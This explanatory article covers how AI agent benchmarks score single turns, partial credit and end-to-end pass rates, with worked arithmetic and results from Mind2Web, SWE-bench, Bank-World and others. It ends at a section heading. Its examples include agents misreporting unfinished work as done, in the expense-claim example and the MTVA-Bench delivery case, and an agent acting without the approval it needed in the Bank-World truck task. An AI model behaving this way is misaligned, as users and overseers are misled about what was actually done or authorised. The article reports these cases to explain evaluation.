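# End-to-end pass rates and partial credit in benchmarks for AI agents

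## What a turn score, a partial score and a pass rate measure

A benchmark for AI agents is a set of tasks and a scoring method used to measure how well an AI system does work that takes many steps. A task might be to fix a fault in a program, change an order in a web shop or fill in a spreadsheet. A benchmark can report how often the system's individual steps were right, how much of each task it completed, or how often it finished the whole task. These figures can differ widely for the same system on the same tasks, so a reader who mistakes one for another can misjudge what the system can do.

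### Agents, turns, runs and trajectories

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of how developers build agents, describes a model coupled to a loop. On each pass, the agent observes its environment, looks up anything relevant in its memory, proposes an action, validates it and carries it out with a tool. The next observation reflects how the action changed the environment.

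A turn is one reply or action by the model in response to what it has seen so far. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the starting state to the moment the agent stops. The trajectory is the record of everything the agent saw and did during the run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, calls a run a "trial" and uses "transcript" and "trace" as alternatives to "trajectory".

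*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of ordinary desktop work on a real operating system, defines the loop formally. At each step the computer is in some state, and the agent receives an observation, such as a screenshot, that shows only part of that state. The agent then takes an action, such as a click at certain coordinates, and the computer moves to a new state. The run ends when the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or when it reaches a step limit, which was 15 in the paper's experiments. A reward function then scores the run from 0 to 1.

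An exam question consists of a prompt, a response and a rule for marking the response, and a wrong answer to one question doesn't change the next. An agent's actions on one turn do change what it finds on the next, which is why Anthropic warns that mistakes can propagate and compound. The marker of an exam also needs only the answer itself, while much of what an agent produces isn't in its text. A flight-booking agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to assessing the whole car under various driving conditions.

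### The three scores

Single-turn accuracy is the share of isolated turns that are correct when a marker scores each on its own:

single-turn accuracy = number of correct turns ÷ number of turns in the test

The criteria for a correct turn depend on the benchmark. In a web task, a turn is usually correct if the agent chooses the right element on the page and performs the right action on it. For tool calls, Mohammadi and colleagues list narrower measures: whether the agent was right to call a tool at all, whether it picked the right one, and whether it identified the parameters the tool needs.

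Partial credit and the pass rate both start from checks. A check is a test of one required result, usually a program that inspects the state the agent left behind. Suppose a task has *m* checks and a run meets *k* of them. Then:

partial credit for the run = *k* ÷ *m*

pass rate = number of runs in which *k* = *m* ÷ number of runs

The pass rate for a single run is either 0 or 1. Other names for the pass rate include success rate, task success rate and task goal completion. A benchmark that gives partial credit normally reports the average partial score over many runs. Using the fraction of checks passed as the partial score treats every check as equally important, and some benchmarks use other rules.

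The pass rate cannot exceed the average partial credit. A run that meets every check adds 1 to both totals, while a run that misses any check adds nothing to the pass total but may still add partial credit. The gap between the two figures depends on how the missed checks are distributed across runs. If ten runs each meet eight out of ten checks, the average credit is 0.8 and the pass rate is 0. If eight runs meet every check and two meet none, the average credit is still 0.8, but the pass rate is also 0.8.

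Single-turn accuracy has no such fixed relation to the partial score or the pass rate. An agent can make many good moves and still not reach the goal, or make a mistake, notice it and recover. The pass rate measures how often the agent reaches the goal, regardless of the quality of its individual turns.

### Example: an expense claim

The following task is invented, and later sections return to it. An employee has come back from a two-day trip abroad and asks an agent to claim the costs. The agent can use the employee's mailbox and files, the staff directory and the company's accounting system. The task has ten required results, with one check for each:

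1. The trip folder holds all four receipts.
2. A claim exists in the employee's name.
3. The claim shows the right travel dates.
4. The amounts agree with the receipts.
5. The hotel bill, which is in a foreign currency, appears at the right exchange rate.
6. Every line carries the right account code.
7. Every line links to its receipt.
8. The employee's manager has approved the claim.
9. The claim has the status "submitted".
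10. The employee has a message with the claim number.

In one run the agent takes 25 turns. It finds the receipts, opens the claim and fills it in correctly, so results 1 to 7 hold. On turn 22 it sends the approval request to a colleague who has the same surname as the manager. It reads the colleague's reply, "Looks fine to me", on turn 23 and presses the submit button on turn 24. The accounting system finds no approval from the manager, so it keeps the claim as a draft and displays a notice. On turn 25 the agent tells the employee that the claim has been submitted, and stops.

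A marker who reviews the trajectory finds fault with turn 22, where the agent misdirected its request, and turn 25, where it made a false report. Pressing the button on turn 24 was reasonable, because the agent had just read what looked like an approval.

| Score | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn accuracy | 23 of 25 turns | 0.92 | Can the model make this move? |
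| Partial credit | 7 of 10 checks | 0.7 | How much of the job got done? |
| Pass | 10 of 10 checks needed | 0 | Is the job done? |

The score in the first row depends on how the turns are scored. A stricter marker would also fault turn 24, because the agent never confirmed who had replied, and the score would fall to 0.88. Benchmarks that score turns from a recording usually give the model the correct history up to each point, so its earlier mistakes don't affect later turns. Under that method, the model would find a genuine approval from the right manager on turn 23. Turns 24 and 25 would then probably both be correct, and the score would rise to 0.96.

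### Who needs which score

Turn scores and partial scores are the most useful to a developer looking for faults. In the expense claim, the score for turn 22 points to a fault in how the agent looks people up in the directory, and the developer can fix and retest that step without rerunning the whole task. Anthropic's guide recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. It gives the example of a support agent that identifies a customer's problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund, and calls this agent "meaningfully better than one that fails immediately". A pass rate counts both agents as failures, so it gives a developer little to work with when most agents fail most tasks.

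For someone deciding whether to buy the agent, the value of seven results out of ten depends on whether a person checks and completes each claim. Without that check, the partial result may do more harm than good, because the employee in the example believes the claim has been submitted and will learn otherwise when the money doesn't arrive. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test from the buyer's point of view. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on tasks from its own work. None of the six, which included the two models at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard it sets for employees.

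Safety evaluators ask whether an agent can complete a dangerous chain of actions, such as breaking into a network, gaining an administrator's rights and copying the data. A single pass is direct evidence that the agent can do this under the test conditions. A high turn score is much weaker evidence, since the agent may fail at the same step every time. Partial credit is still useful as a warning, because a human accomplice might supply the missing step.

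### From exam questions to live environments

Earlier language models were tested mainly on single-turn questions with a right answer. One widely used set, by Hendrycks and colleagues, covers 57 subjects in fields such as mathematics and law, and the score is the share of answers that are correct. *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a dialogue needs to be judged as a whole. An agent may answer each question correctly and still fail overall because its replies are inconsistent or confusing.

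*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) applied the exam format to actions by recording people doing over 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites. Paid workers demonstrated each task in a browser, taking 7.3 actions on average, and the researchers saved the pages. At each step, the model received the task, the current page and the correct earlier actions, and had to predict the next action. A step succeeded if the model chose the right element and operation, and a task succeeded only if every step did. On new tasks from websites seen in training, the model with the highest step success rate got 52.0% of steps right, but got every step right in only 5.2% of tasks.

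*AgentBench* (2023), a collection of tests for agents that included web tasks of this type, made step success its main web metric because models completed so few tasks. Step success could still distinguish between weak models, but it did not measure whether they finished a task. Some turn scores measured even less. One *Mind2Web* metric compares only the type of operation and any text the model enters. Most of the recorded actions are clicks, and *Ponder & Press* (2024), a paper on an agent that controls a computer through its screen, found that answering "click" every time scored over 80% on this metric. Doing so did lower the step success rate, because it failed every step that required a different operation.

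Another weakness of recordings, which Deng and colleagues acknowledged, is that a model fails as soon as it takes an action nobody recorded, even if that action would have led to the goal by another path. Xie and colleagues later gave this as a main reason for building an environment that an agent can operate.

Benchmarks for calls to software functions developed in a similar way. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) scores a call by parsing it into its grammatical structure. This method extends easily to thousands of functions because none of them has to be run, but it can miss an invented value in a well-formed call. The project's software page, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, lists single and parallel calls in the first version, multi-turn and multi-step tasks in the third, and web search and memory in the fourth. Patil and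 colleagues found that leading models excelled at single-turn calls, but that memory, decisions in changing conditions and long chains of reasoning remained open problems.

Only weeks after *Mind2Web*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) released *WebArena*, which scores agents by their results in a working environment. It has working copies of four kinds of website (a shop, a forum, a site for software projects and a content management system) and 812 tasks. One task asks the agent to find Pittsburgh's art museums in an encyclopedia, plan a route between them on a map and write the route into a file in a software project. The benchmark then checks that file. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026), a paper on a browser agent, gives the scoring rule as a formula in which success is 1 if the agent's answer matches the reference answer or, for tasks that change something, if the final state passes a validation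 program, and 0 otherwise. The score does not depend on the steps the agent took. At launch, the best agent completed 14.41% of the tasks and people completed 78.24%.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same principle to programming. It gave models 2,294 reported problems from 12 public software projects and had them write a patch, a file of changes to the code, for each one. A patch counts only if it applies without error and passes all the associated tests, which check that it fixes the reported problem and doesn't break what already worked. The best model at launch, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the problems. A smaller model that the researchers trained produced patches that applied in 53.62% of cases and resolved the problem in 0.70%. A score for well-formed patches would have ranked that model above Claude 2, whose patches applied less often.

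*OSWorld* followed in April 2024 with 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Its scripts check the files, settings and other traces left at the end of a task, and can give a fractional score for reaching part of the goal. The best model scored 12.24%, compared with 72.36% for people.

These launch figures are now out of date. R&D World (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified. Both benchmarks are revised versions of the originals, so the old and new percentages are not strictly comparable. The first models tested on SWE-bench also wrote each patch in a single pass, using files that a search program had selected, whereas an agent can now search the code, run the tests and correct its work.

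## Why good turns do not add up to a finished task

An agent can get nearly every turn right and still finish few of its tasks, partly because a long task gives it many chances to make a mistake and one mistake can fail the whole task. Whether it finishes also depends on how errors cluster, whether the agent repairs them, and whether actions that look right separately also fit together.

### The arithmetic of many steps

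Suppose a task has *n* required steps and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, whatever happened on the others. The chance of getting the first two right is *p* × *p*, and each further step multiplies the result by *p* again:

chance of finishing the task = *p*ⁿ

If every step must be right and errors are independent, an agent that is right on 95% of steps finishes a 20-step task with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Over 100 steps, the probability falls to about 0.6%. For a 50% chance of finishing 100 steps, the agent would need a per-step accuracy of about 99.3% (the hundredth root of 0.5), or roughly one error in 145 steps.

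The same formula gives the length of task an agent can manage. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write the number of steps an agent can complete with success rate *s* as:

*H* = ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*)

With the success rate *s* set at 50%, an agent with 99% accuracy per step can complete tasks of about 69 steps, and one with 99.5% can complete tasks of about 138. A single-step test would show a gain of only half a percentage point, even though the agent can complete tasks twice as long. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the task length at any starting accuracy. Going from 90% to 95%, for example, raises it from 6.6 steps to 13.5.

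The formula assumes that every step is required, all steps are equally hard, an error on one step does not affect the others, and the agent never repairs an error. Real tasks break all of these assumptions, in some cases raising the pass rate above what the formula predicts and in others lowering it.

### When steps affect one another

An agent that attempts a 20-turn task 20 times and gets 20 of the 400 turns wrong has a single-turn accuracy of 95%. If each run contains one error, no run passes. If one run goes wrong at the first turn and never recovers, and the other 19 are flawless, the pass rate is 95%. A single-turn accuracy of 95% over 20 turns is therefore compatible with any pass rate from 0 to 95%, depending on how the errors cluster.

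When success at one step affects the chance of success at later steps, the chance of finishing the task is a product of conditional probabilities: the chance of getting step 1 right, times the chance of getting step 2 right given that step 1 was right, and so on. This formula holds for any task that requires every step to be right. A test that scores each turn separately doesn't necessarily give these conditional probabilities.

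Repairing errors raises the pass rate. If an agent notices and fixes a share *r* of its errors before they do harm, its effective accuracy per step is *p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*. With *p* at 95% and half of the errors repaired, effective accuracy is 97.5%, and the chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36% to 60%. In the expense claim, the accounting system displayed a notice when it kept the claim as a draft. An agent that acted on the notice could have gone back to the right manager, and the misdirected request would have added only a few turns. The agent may be unable to undo other errors, such as a payment to the wrong account.

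Differences in difficulty can lower or raise the pass rate even when the average success rate per step stays the same. An agent that succeeds on 95% of steps, whatever the step or task, finishes about 36% of 20-step tasks. If 19 of the steps instead succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 19% of the time, the average is still 95%, but the chance of finishing falls to about 16% because every run has to get past the hard step. Differences between tasks raise the pass rate. If the agent gets every step right on half of the tasks and 90% of steps right on the other half, the average is again 95%, but it finishes about 56% of the tasks, most of them easy ones.

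An early error can also make later ones more likely. In the expense claim, the agent sent its request to the wrong colleague, got a reply that looked like an approval, and then submitted the claim.

### Whether the failure rate stays constant

Sinha and colleagues tested how length affects models on a task that needs almost no planning. They gave each model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Every model except the two smallest was close to perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model would take about 69 turns to make a mistake in half of its runs.

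To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length alone reduced accuracy. Adding more errors to the history reduced it further, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew, but were no less affected by errors in it. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

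Self-conditioning lowers single-turn accuracy more than it lowers a strict pass rate. In the running-total task, a run fails at its first error, so the later errors that self-conditioning causes do not affect the pass rate. Later errors matter when the agent could still have repaired the first one, or when a benchmark gives partial credit for work done after it.

The experiment also shows that strong models can have nearly equal step accuracy and still differ greatly in how many steps they can complete. Asked for many additions in one reply, GPT-5 completed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. Under the simple formula, that means GPT-5 made one error in about 9,800 steps (99.99% accuracy) and Claude 4 Sonnet made one in about 1,900 (99.95%). The models date from 2025. The task has one correct plan and gives no credit for self-correction, so these lengths do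 not apply to office work or programming.

For more realistic tasks, the best-known account of failure over time is the half-life model. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, reanalysed results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. METR had measured each task by the time a person needs for it. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each of those human minutes. This is *p*ⁿ with minutes in place of steps, and it gives each agent a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time:

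chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ half-life)

In Ord's half-life model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model also predicts that an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best AI model in the data, METR estimated 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, which is about a quarter as long. Ord considered the difference between a quarter and a third to be within the margin of error. He found that his curve fitted the data roughly as well as METR's, which has one more adjustable parameter.

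The human results fitted a constant failure rate less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would put their success near 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that pooling people of different ability could produce the same curve.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis after a new analysis fitted the same kind of data with a Weibull curve, which adds a number *k* for how the failure rate changes during a task. A *k* of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower *k* means a rate that falls as the task goes on. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that *k* was below 1 for every model, near 0.6 for most of them, and about 0.37 for people.

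The two curves agree at the half-life and differ on either side of it. For a task four times as long as the half-life, a constant rate gives a 6% chance of success and a *k* of 0.6 gives 20%. For tasks shorter than the half-life, the constant rate gives the higher chance. An agent with a half-life of one hour would reach 99% reliability on tasks of about 52 seconds under a constant rate, but only on tasks of about 3 seconds with a *k* of 0.6.

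Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that these curves don't establish what happens within a task. If every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are harder per minute than others, the long tasks that agents complete will mostly be easy ones, and the combined curve will look like a falling failure rate. Zhao simulated such data with *k* set to 1 for every task, and the standard fit estimated *k* at 0.53.

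Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations, because large differences between tasks make runs of one task tend to pass or fail together. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model in the main analyses. Several of the strongest models showed signs of a rising rate. That result weakened or disappeared in some subsets, including the newer tasks that people had actually been timed on.

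The first part of a long task can also be harder than the same part on its own. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which a 24-step task was the first 24 steps of a 48-step task. Qwen3-8B got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the shared steps fell by about 31 percentage points when the task grew from 48 steps to 96. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop in both models.

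Both are small open models and the tasks involved no tools, so the size of the effect may differ for agents. The result still undermines the common shortcut of measuring accuracy on short, separate steps and raising it to the power of the task length. The constant rate remains useful as a baseline, but success rates at different task lengths cannot establish whether an agent's risk of failure rises, falls or stays level during a task.

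### Steps and whole tasks on the same benchmark

In the 2023 Mind2Web results, the model with the highest step success got 52.0% of steps right, and tasks averaged 7.3 actions. The formula predicts that the model would get every step right in about 0.8% of tasks, but Deng and colleagues measured 5.2%. The most likely explanation is that tasks differ in length and difficulty, so short, easy tasks account for most of the passes.

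That figure does not include mistakes caused by earlier mistakes, because the scoring supplies the correct history at every step. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) used the same scoring. Task success is lower than step success entirely because a task passes only if every step is right.

A higher step score did not always mean more finished tasks, either. A smaller version of the same model got fewer steps right, 50.3%, but completed more tasks, 7.1%. The difference is about five of the test's 252 tasks, which could be chance. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) has since reported a much higher completion rate for its browser agent, more than 88% of 66 hard Mind2Web tasks, with no partial credit.

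### Bank-World: correct decisions and unfinished work

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) provides recent evidence from stronger agents on 50 tasks at two simulated banks. Agents work with customer records, account histories, agreements and correspondence, and they can post transactions, update records and send messages. Rupawalla tested four models: OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and xAI's Grok 4.7. Each model attempted every task eight times, for a total of 1,600 attempts.

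Half of the tasks in Bank-World are "single-turn", which here means that the user gives the assignment and then sends nothing more. The term has a different meaning in "single-turn accuracy", because the agent still has to take many actions with its tools. In one refund task, for example, it must ask another department to get missing instructions from an account's co-owner. In the other half, the "multi-turn" tasks, a simulated bank employee supplies information, approves or refuses requests and changes instructions during the task.

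Programs check the recorded actions and the final state, and a language model judges requirements that a program cannot easily test. An attempt passes only if it meets every requirement that applies. For the single-turn tasks, Rupawalla also reports separately whether the agent reached an acceptable main decision and whether it carried out the required actions. Readers can then see how many correct decisions led to finished work.

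| Model | Accepted main decisions, out of 200 attempts | Accepted decisions without the required actions | Full passes, out of 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 145 | 40 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 127 | 39 | 84 |
| Grok 4.7 | 127 | 48 | 68 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 175 | 46 | 110 |
| All four | 574 of 800 | 173 | 339 of 800 |

The agents reached an accepted decision in 574 of the 800 single-turn attempts (72%), but in 173 of those they did not complete the required actions. Of the remaining 401 attempts, 339 also met the other requirements and passed, which is 42% of all attempts. Scoring only the decision would also have ranked Gemini above Opus, although Opus completed more tasks.

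Conditional probabilities matter here because correct decisions and correct actions tended to occur together. Agents made the right decision in 72% of attempts and completed the required actions in 415, or 52%. If the two were independent, agents would have got both right in about 37% of attempts (0.72 × 0.52). They actually got both right in 50%, because agents that made the wrong decision almost never took the right actions.

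Three of the 25 tasks account for 83 of the 173 unfinished attempts, so the overall rate depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark includes.

One task shows a failure that the formula leaves out. The agent had to credit a merchant's account for two returned payments and charge a processing fee for each. In 27 of 32 attempts, the agent charged the fees twice. It deducted fees of $137.80 and $206.40 from the payments, credited the remaining $8,669.18 and $6,272.91, and then charged both fees again as separate transactions. In 23 of these attempts, the merchant ended up $344.20 short. In the other four, all by Grok, the agent also overlooked an earlier refund, so the merchant received too much despite the double charge. Each of the four models made the mistake in at least five of its eight attempts.

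A grader who checks one transaction at a time might accept each of them. Crediting the amount after fees is a reasonable way to handle a return, and so is crediting the full amount and charging the fee separately, but the agents combined the two methods. Improving the accuracy of separately judged turns would not prevent this error, because the turns are wrong only in combination. A grader can find it only by checking the final balance or the transactions together.

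The final amounts can also be right when the agent had no permission to produce them. In a multi-turn task about the sale of a truck, Sol divided the money correctly in two of eight attempts. Both failed because it had posted a loan repayment $20.47 below the bank-approved amount without asking for new approval. Opus divided the money correctly in all eight attempts but met the requirement on reporting the status of the truck's title in only four, and passed the whole task in two.

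The benchmark is limited evidence about banking in general. Its developer wrote the 50 tasks with help from language models, including some of those tested, and the environments are private. GPT-6.1 Sol was both the main judge and one of the models tested. When Opus judged the same attempts, it agreed with Sol on 97.8% of single-turn passes and failures. Both judges could still be wrong, but their agreement makes it unlikely that the gap between decisions and completed work depends on which of them judged.

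### From function calls to completed calls and tickets

Tests of function calling show a similar gap. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) simulated telephone calls to 49 customer-service agents. A language model played the caller, and a simulated back office responded to the arguments the agent sent. Across 490 scenarios, six of the seven models earned 82.3% to 88.7% of the available points for calling the right tools, but only 42.4% to 73.3% for reaching the result the caller had asked for.

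In the researchers' example, a caller wants to move a delivery. The agent picks the right function but sends a garbled tracking number, acts before the caller has agreed to the new date, receives an error and then says that everything is confirmed. A test that checked only the function name would mark this correct. Each model attempted each scenario only once, and a language model judged part of the result. The figures are shares of points, which include partial credit, so they are not pass rates.

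*CirrusBench* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared single replies with whole support tickets from a cloud-computing service. It divided each ticket into checkpoints, the points where the assistant had to make a decision or provide part of the solution. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, passed between 40% and 45% of the separate subtasks, depending on input length, but resolved 16.7% of whole tickets that needed tools and 23.8% of those that did not.

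| Checkpoints in the ticket | GPT-5's success rate | Prediction from the one-checkpoint rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| 2 | 28.1% | 21.0% |
| 3 | 17.4% | 9.6% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 4.4% |
| 5 or more | 5.3% | 2.0% or less |

Success falls steeply as checkpoints are added, but less steeply than *p*ⁿ predicts. Differences between tickets could explain this, as on Mind2Web. The procedure may also contribute, because a run can continue after a rejected reply if the customer's next recorded message still makes sense.

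Marking errors compound over a task, just as the agent's own errors do. Yu and colleagues used a language model to judge replies, and the model agreed with human experts on about 91% of a sample of 141. If a judge wrongly rejects one good reply in twelve, and a run passes only if every reply is accepted, an agent that makes no mistakes will pass only about 65% of tickets with five checkpoints. A judge accurate enough for single turns may therefore be too unreliable for long tasks.

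### Whether sudden jumps come from the metric

The steepness of *p*ⁿ has led to a dispute about how to interpret progress. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that these jumps in ability may come from the metric. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument, all-or-nothing measures such as exact match show sharp jumps where the underlying measures improve smoothly.

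The algebra is the same as for steps in a task. Suppose each new model makes half as many errors per step as the one before:

| Accuracy per step | 20-step tasks finished | 100-step tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | less than 0.1% |
| 90% | 12.2% | less than 0.1% |
| 95% | 35.8% | 0.6% |
| 97.5% | 60.3% | 8.0% |
| 98.75% | 77.8% | 28.4% |
| 99.4% | 88.2% | 53.4% |

The first column improves steadily, but in the last column the pass rate stays near zero for three models and then climbs to more than half over the next three. This happens without any abrupt change in the models because the slope of *p*ⁿ, which is *n* × *p*ⁿ⁻¹, is tiny while *p* is low and approaches *n* as *p* approaches 1. On a 100-step task, an agent close to perfect gains nearly one percentage point in its pass rate for each 0.01 percentage points of accuracy it gains per step.

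This is a strong argument for partial credit. If a benchmark counts each of the 100 steps as one check, average partial credit equals the first column, and a developer can see progress that the pass rate doesn't show. The problem is worse on a small benchmark. With 50 tasks and a true pass rate of 1.2%, an agent has a better than even chance of passing none, which makes it look the same as an agent that cannot do the work.

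*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps in performance but that others persist. For example, models trained in the same way from different random starting points sometimes fall into two distinct groups.

Even when a jump comes from the metric, it can matter to the person using the agent. Someone who needs a 100-step task finished, and cannot use a partial result or easily complete it, gets almost nothing from the first three agents in the table, while the last one finishes more than half of such tasks. For this user, the pass rate reflects an agent's value better than accuracy per step does, and the agents' usefulness rises suddenly even though the underlying progress was gradual. Sinha and colleagues use the same algebra to argue that gains that look small on short tests may have great economic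 value if an agent's value depends on the length of task it can complete.

The reply is weaker when the parts are useful on their own. An agent that translates 100 separate letters and gets 95 right has done most of the job, provided someone can find the five bad ones. A strict pass rate would count that run as a failure, and a later jump in the pass rate would not reflect a jump in the number of usable letters.

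## Writing the task and the check of its end result

Benchmark builders commonly start by picking a goal for the agent. They then fix the starting state, provide tools and rules, specify the required end state, write a program to check that state, and restore the starting state before each run. An error at any step can cause the check to fail an agent that achieved the goal or pass one that didn't.

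### The goal and the starting state

A goal should be something a person would really ask for, such as "Please claim the costs of my trip." An instruction like "Open a new claim and type 214.50 in the third field" leaves the agent little to do, because the builder has already done the planning. Realistic goals can come from past work. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from a real company's records, with identifying details removed, and two industry experts turned eight events from its history into tasks.

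The starting state is everything that exists when the run begins, such as files, messages, accounts and database records. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks for 20 web applications that run on the tester's own machines. Each application starts with data such as documents, messages and calendar entries, and the agent gets an account that was already in use. Running private copies keeps the software version and the data fixed, while a live website can change from one week to the next.

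The amount of irrelevant material in the starting state affects the score. Hua and Lian measured this by giving three agents (Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol) the same tasks under two conditions. In one, the agent could open every file that an employee in that position could see, which for some positions meant 775 files. In the other, it received only the files one of the experts had picked for the task, typically nine. The instructions, grading criteria and agent settings stayed the same across 192 runs.

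The agents met 68.0% of the criteria with the full set of files and 76.7% with an expert's selection of those files. This "criterion pass rate" counts single requirements, so it is closer to partial credit than to the pass rate for whole runs. The selection helped because it made the evidence easier to find. Agents read the evidence they needed for 72.8% of criteria with the full set and for 90.4% with the selection. Once they had read it, they did about equally well with the full set (84.2%) and the selection (82.7%).

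The selection also cut Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.6 from 14.2 to 7.7 percentage points, so a benchmark built around the task can hide a difference in how well agents search. Swapping one expert's files for the other's changed the score on a task by 6.6 points on average. On one task the selections lowered the score by 13.0 points, possibly because the experts had left out related records that explained the evidence. With eight tasks from one company, the size of the main effect is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 15.6 points). A builder who wants to measure office work still has good reason to leave irrelevant files in. For the expense claim, the mailbox would include receipts from earlier trips and a hotel booking confirmation that looks like the bill.

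### Tools, rules and simulated people

The agent needs a tool for every required result. The tools also determine which rules it can break. For example, an accounting system can enforce the rule that a manager must approve each claim by refusing to submit unapproved ones. If the system accepted any claim, only the agent's own care would prevent a breach.

Many tasks also need someone for the agent to talk to. In τ-bench, a customer service benchmark that the company Sierra launched in June 2024, a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. The builder gives this simulated user a goal and some facts, and the agent must ask for what it needs while following a written company policy. A user who reveals facts only when asked makes the agent work out what information is missing, a skill that a complete written instruction would not test.

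Simulated users make mistakes, and a wrong answer from the user can make an agent fail a task even when the agent did nothing wrong. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reported that the simulated user in τ-bench's shop tasks had an error rate of 40% and a critical error rate of 12%. In its own tasks about telephone faults, the rates were 16% and 6%, which it achieved by giving the simulated customer a simulated phone. When the agent asks what the status bar shows, the customer looks it up on the phone and is less likely to invent an answer. For minor characters, such as a manager who only approves or refuses, a short program with fixed replies is more predictable than a language model.

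### The expense claim as a specification

| Part of the task | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "I'm back from my trip. Please submit my expenses and send me the claim number." |
| Starting state | Four receipts from the trip in the mailbox, among older ones; no claim for this trip; a colleague with the manager's surname in the directory |
| Tools | Search and send mail, read and save files, search the directory, create, edit and submit claims |
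| Rules | The company's expenses policy: save receipts in the trip folder, convert foreign bills at the rate for the day of payment, link every line to its receipt, get the manager's approval before submitting |
| Simulated people | The employee names the project to charge, which determines the account codes, but only if asked; the manager approves a complete claim; the colleague answers "Looks fine to me" |
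| Required end state | The ten results listed earlier |
| Must stay unchanged | Other claims, existing mail and files, other people's records |

A query on the state the agent left behind checks each of the ten results. The check on amounts compares the claim with figures that the builder stored in advance. The check on approval reads the approver's identity and the time of approval from the accounting system, so a reply from the wrong person doesn't count. The check on the final message searches the employee's inbox for the claim number, regardless of the wording around it. For the second result, the query should require exactly one claim for the trip, because requiring at least one would pass an agent that filed the claim twice.

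### Why the checks read the end state

Mind2Web's scoring marked any unrecorded action as wrong, even if it led to the goal. Checking the end state avoids this problem. In the expense claim task, such a check accepts an agent that searches for the hotel bill by name, opens every message from that week, or mistypes an amount and then corrects it.

τ-bench does store a reference sequence of tool calls for each task, but the agent doesn't have to repeat it. As Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, describes the scoring, the program carries out the reference calls on the database and compares the result with the state the agent left. It also looks for certain required strings in what the agent told the customer. The recorded path serves only to calculate the expected result. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, which came out in March 2026, added a banking domain and still scores its tasks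 by the updates to the database, however convincing the conversation sounds.

Barres and colleagues built each of their telephone tasks from small faults, and gave each fault three kinds of function. An initialisation function creates the fault, for example by switching on airplane mode. A solution function repairs it. An assertion function tests a condition on the final state, such as whether the phone has a connection. By combining 15 groups of faults, they generated 2,285 tasks with checks already attached.

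Comparing the whole database with an expected one detects any unwanted change, but it works only if the task has a single correct end state. When several end states are correct, separate assertions can allow for them, but they don't detect unwanted changes to anything they don't check.

Some requirements concern how the agent reaches the end result. For example, the manager must approve the claim before the agent submits it. The accounting system records the times of approval and submission, so a check can compare them without prescribing the other steps. WebArena-Pro goes further and includes criteria on the agent's actions, such as whether it viewed a particular chat history. These criteria guard against lucky guesses on questions with short answers, but an agent that found the same information elsewhere can fail them.

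### Unwanted side effects

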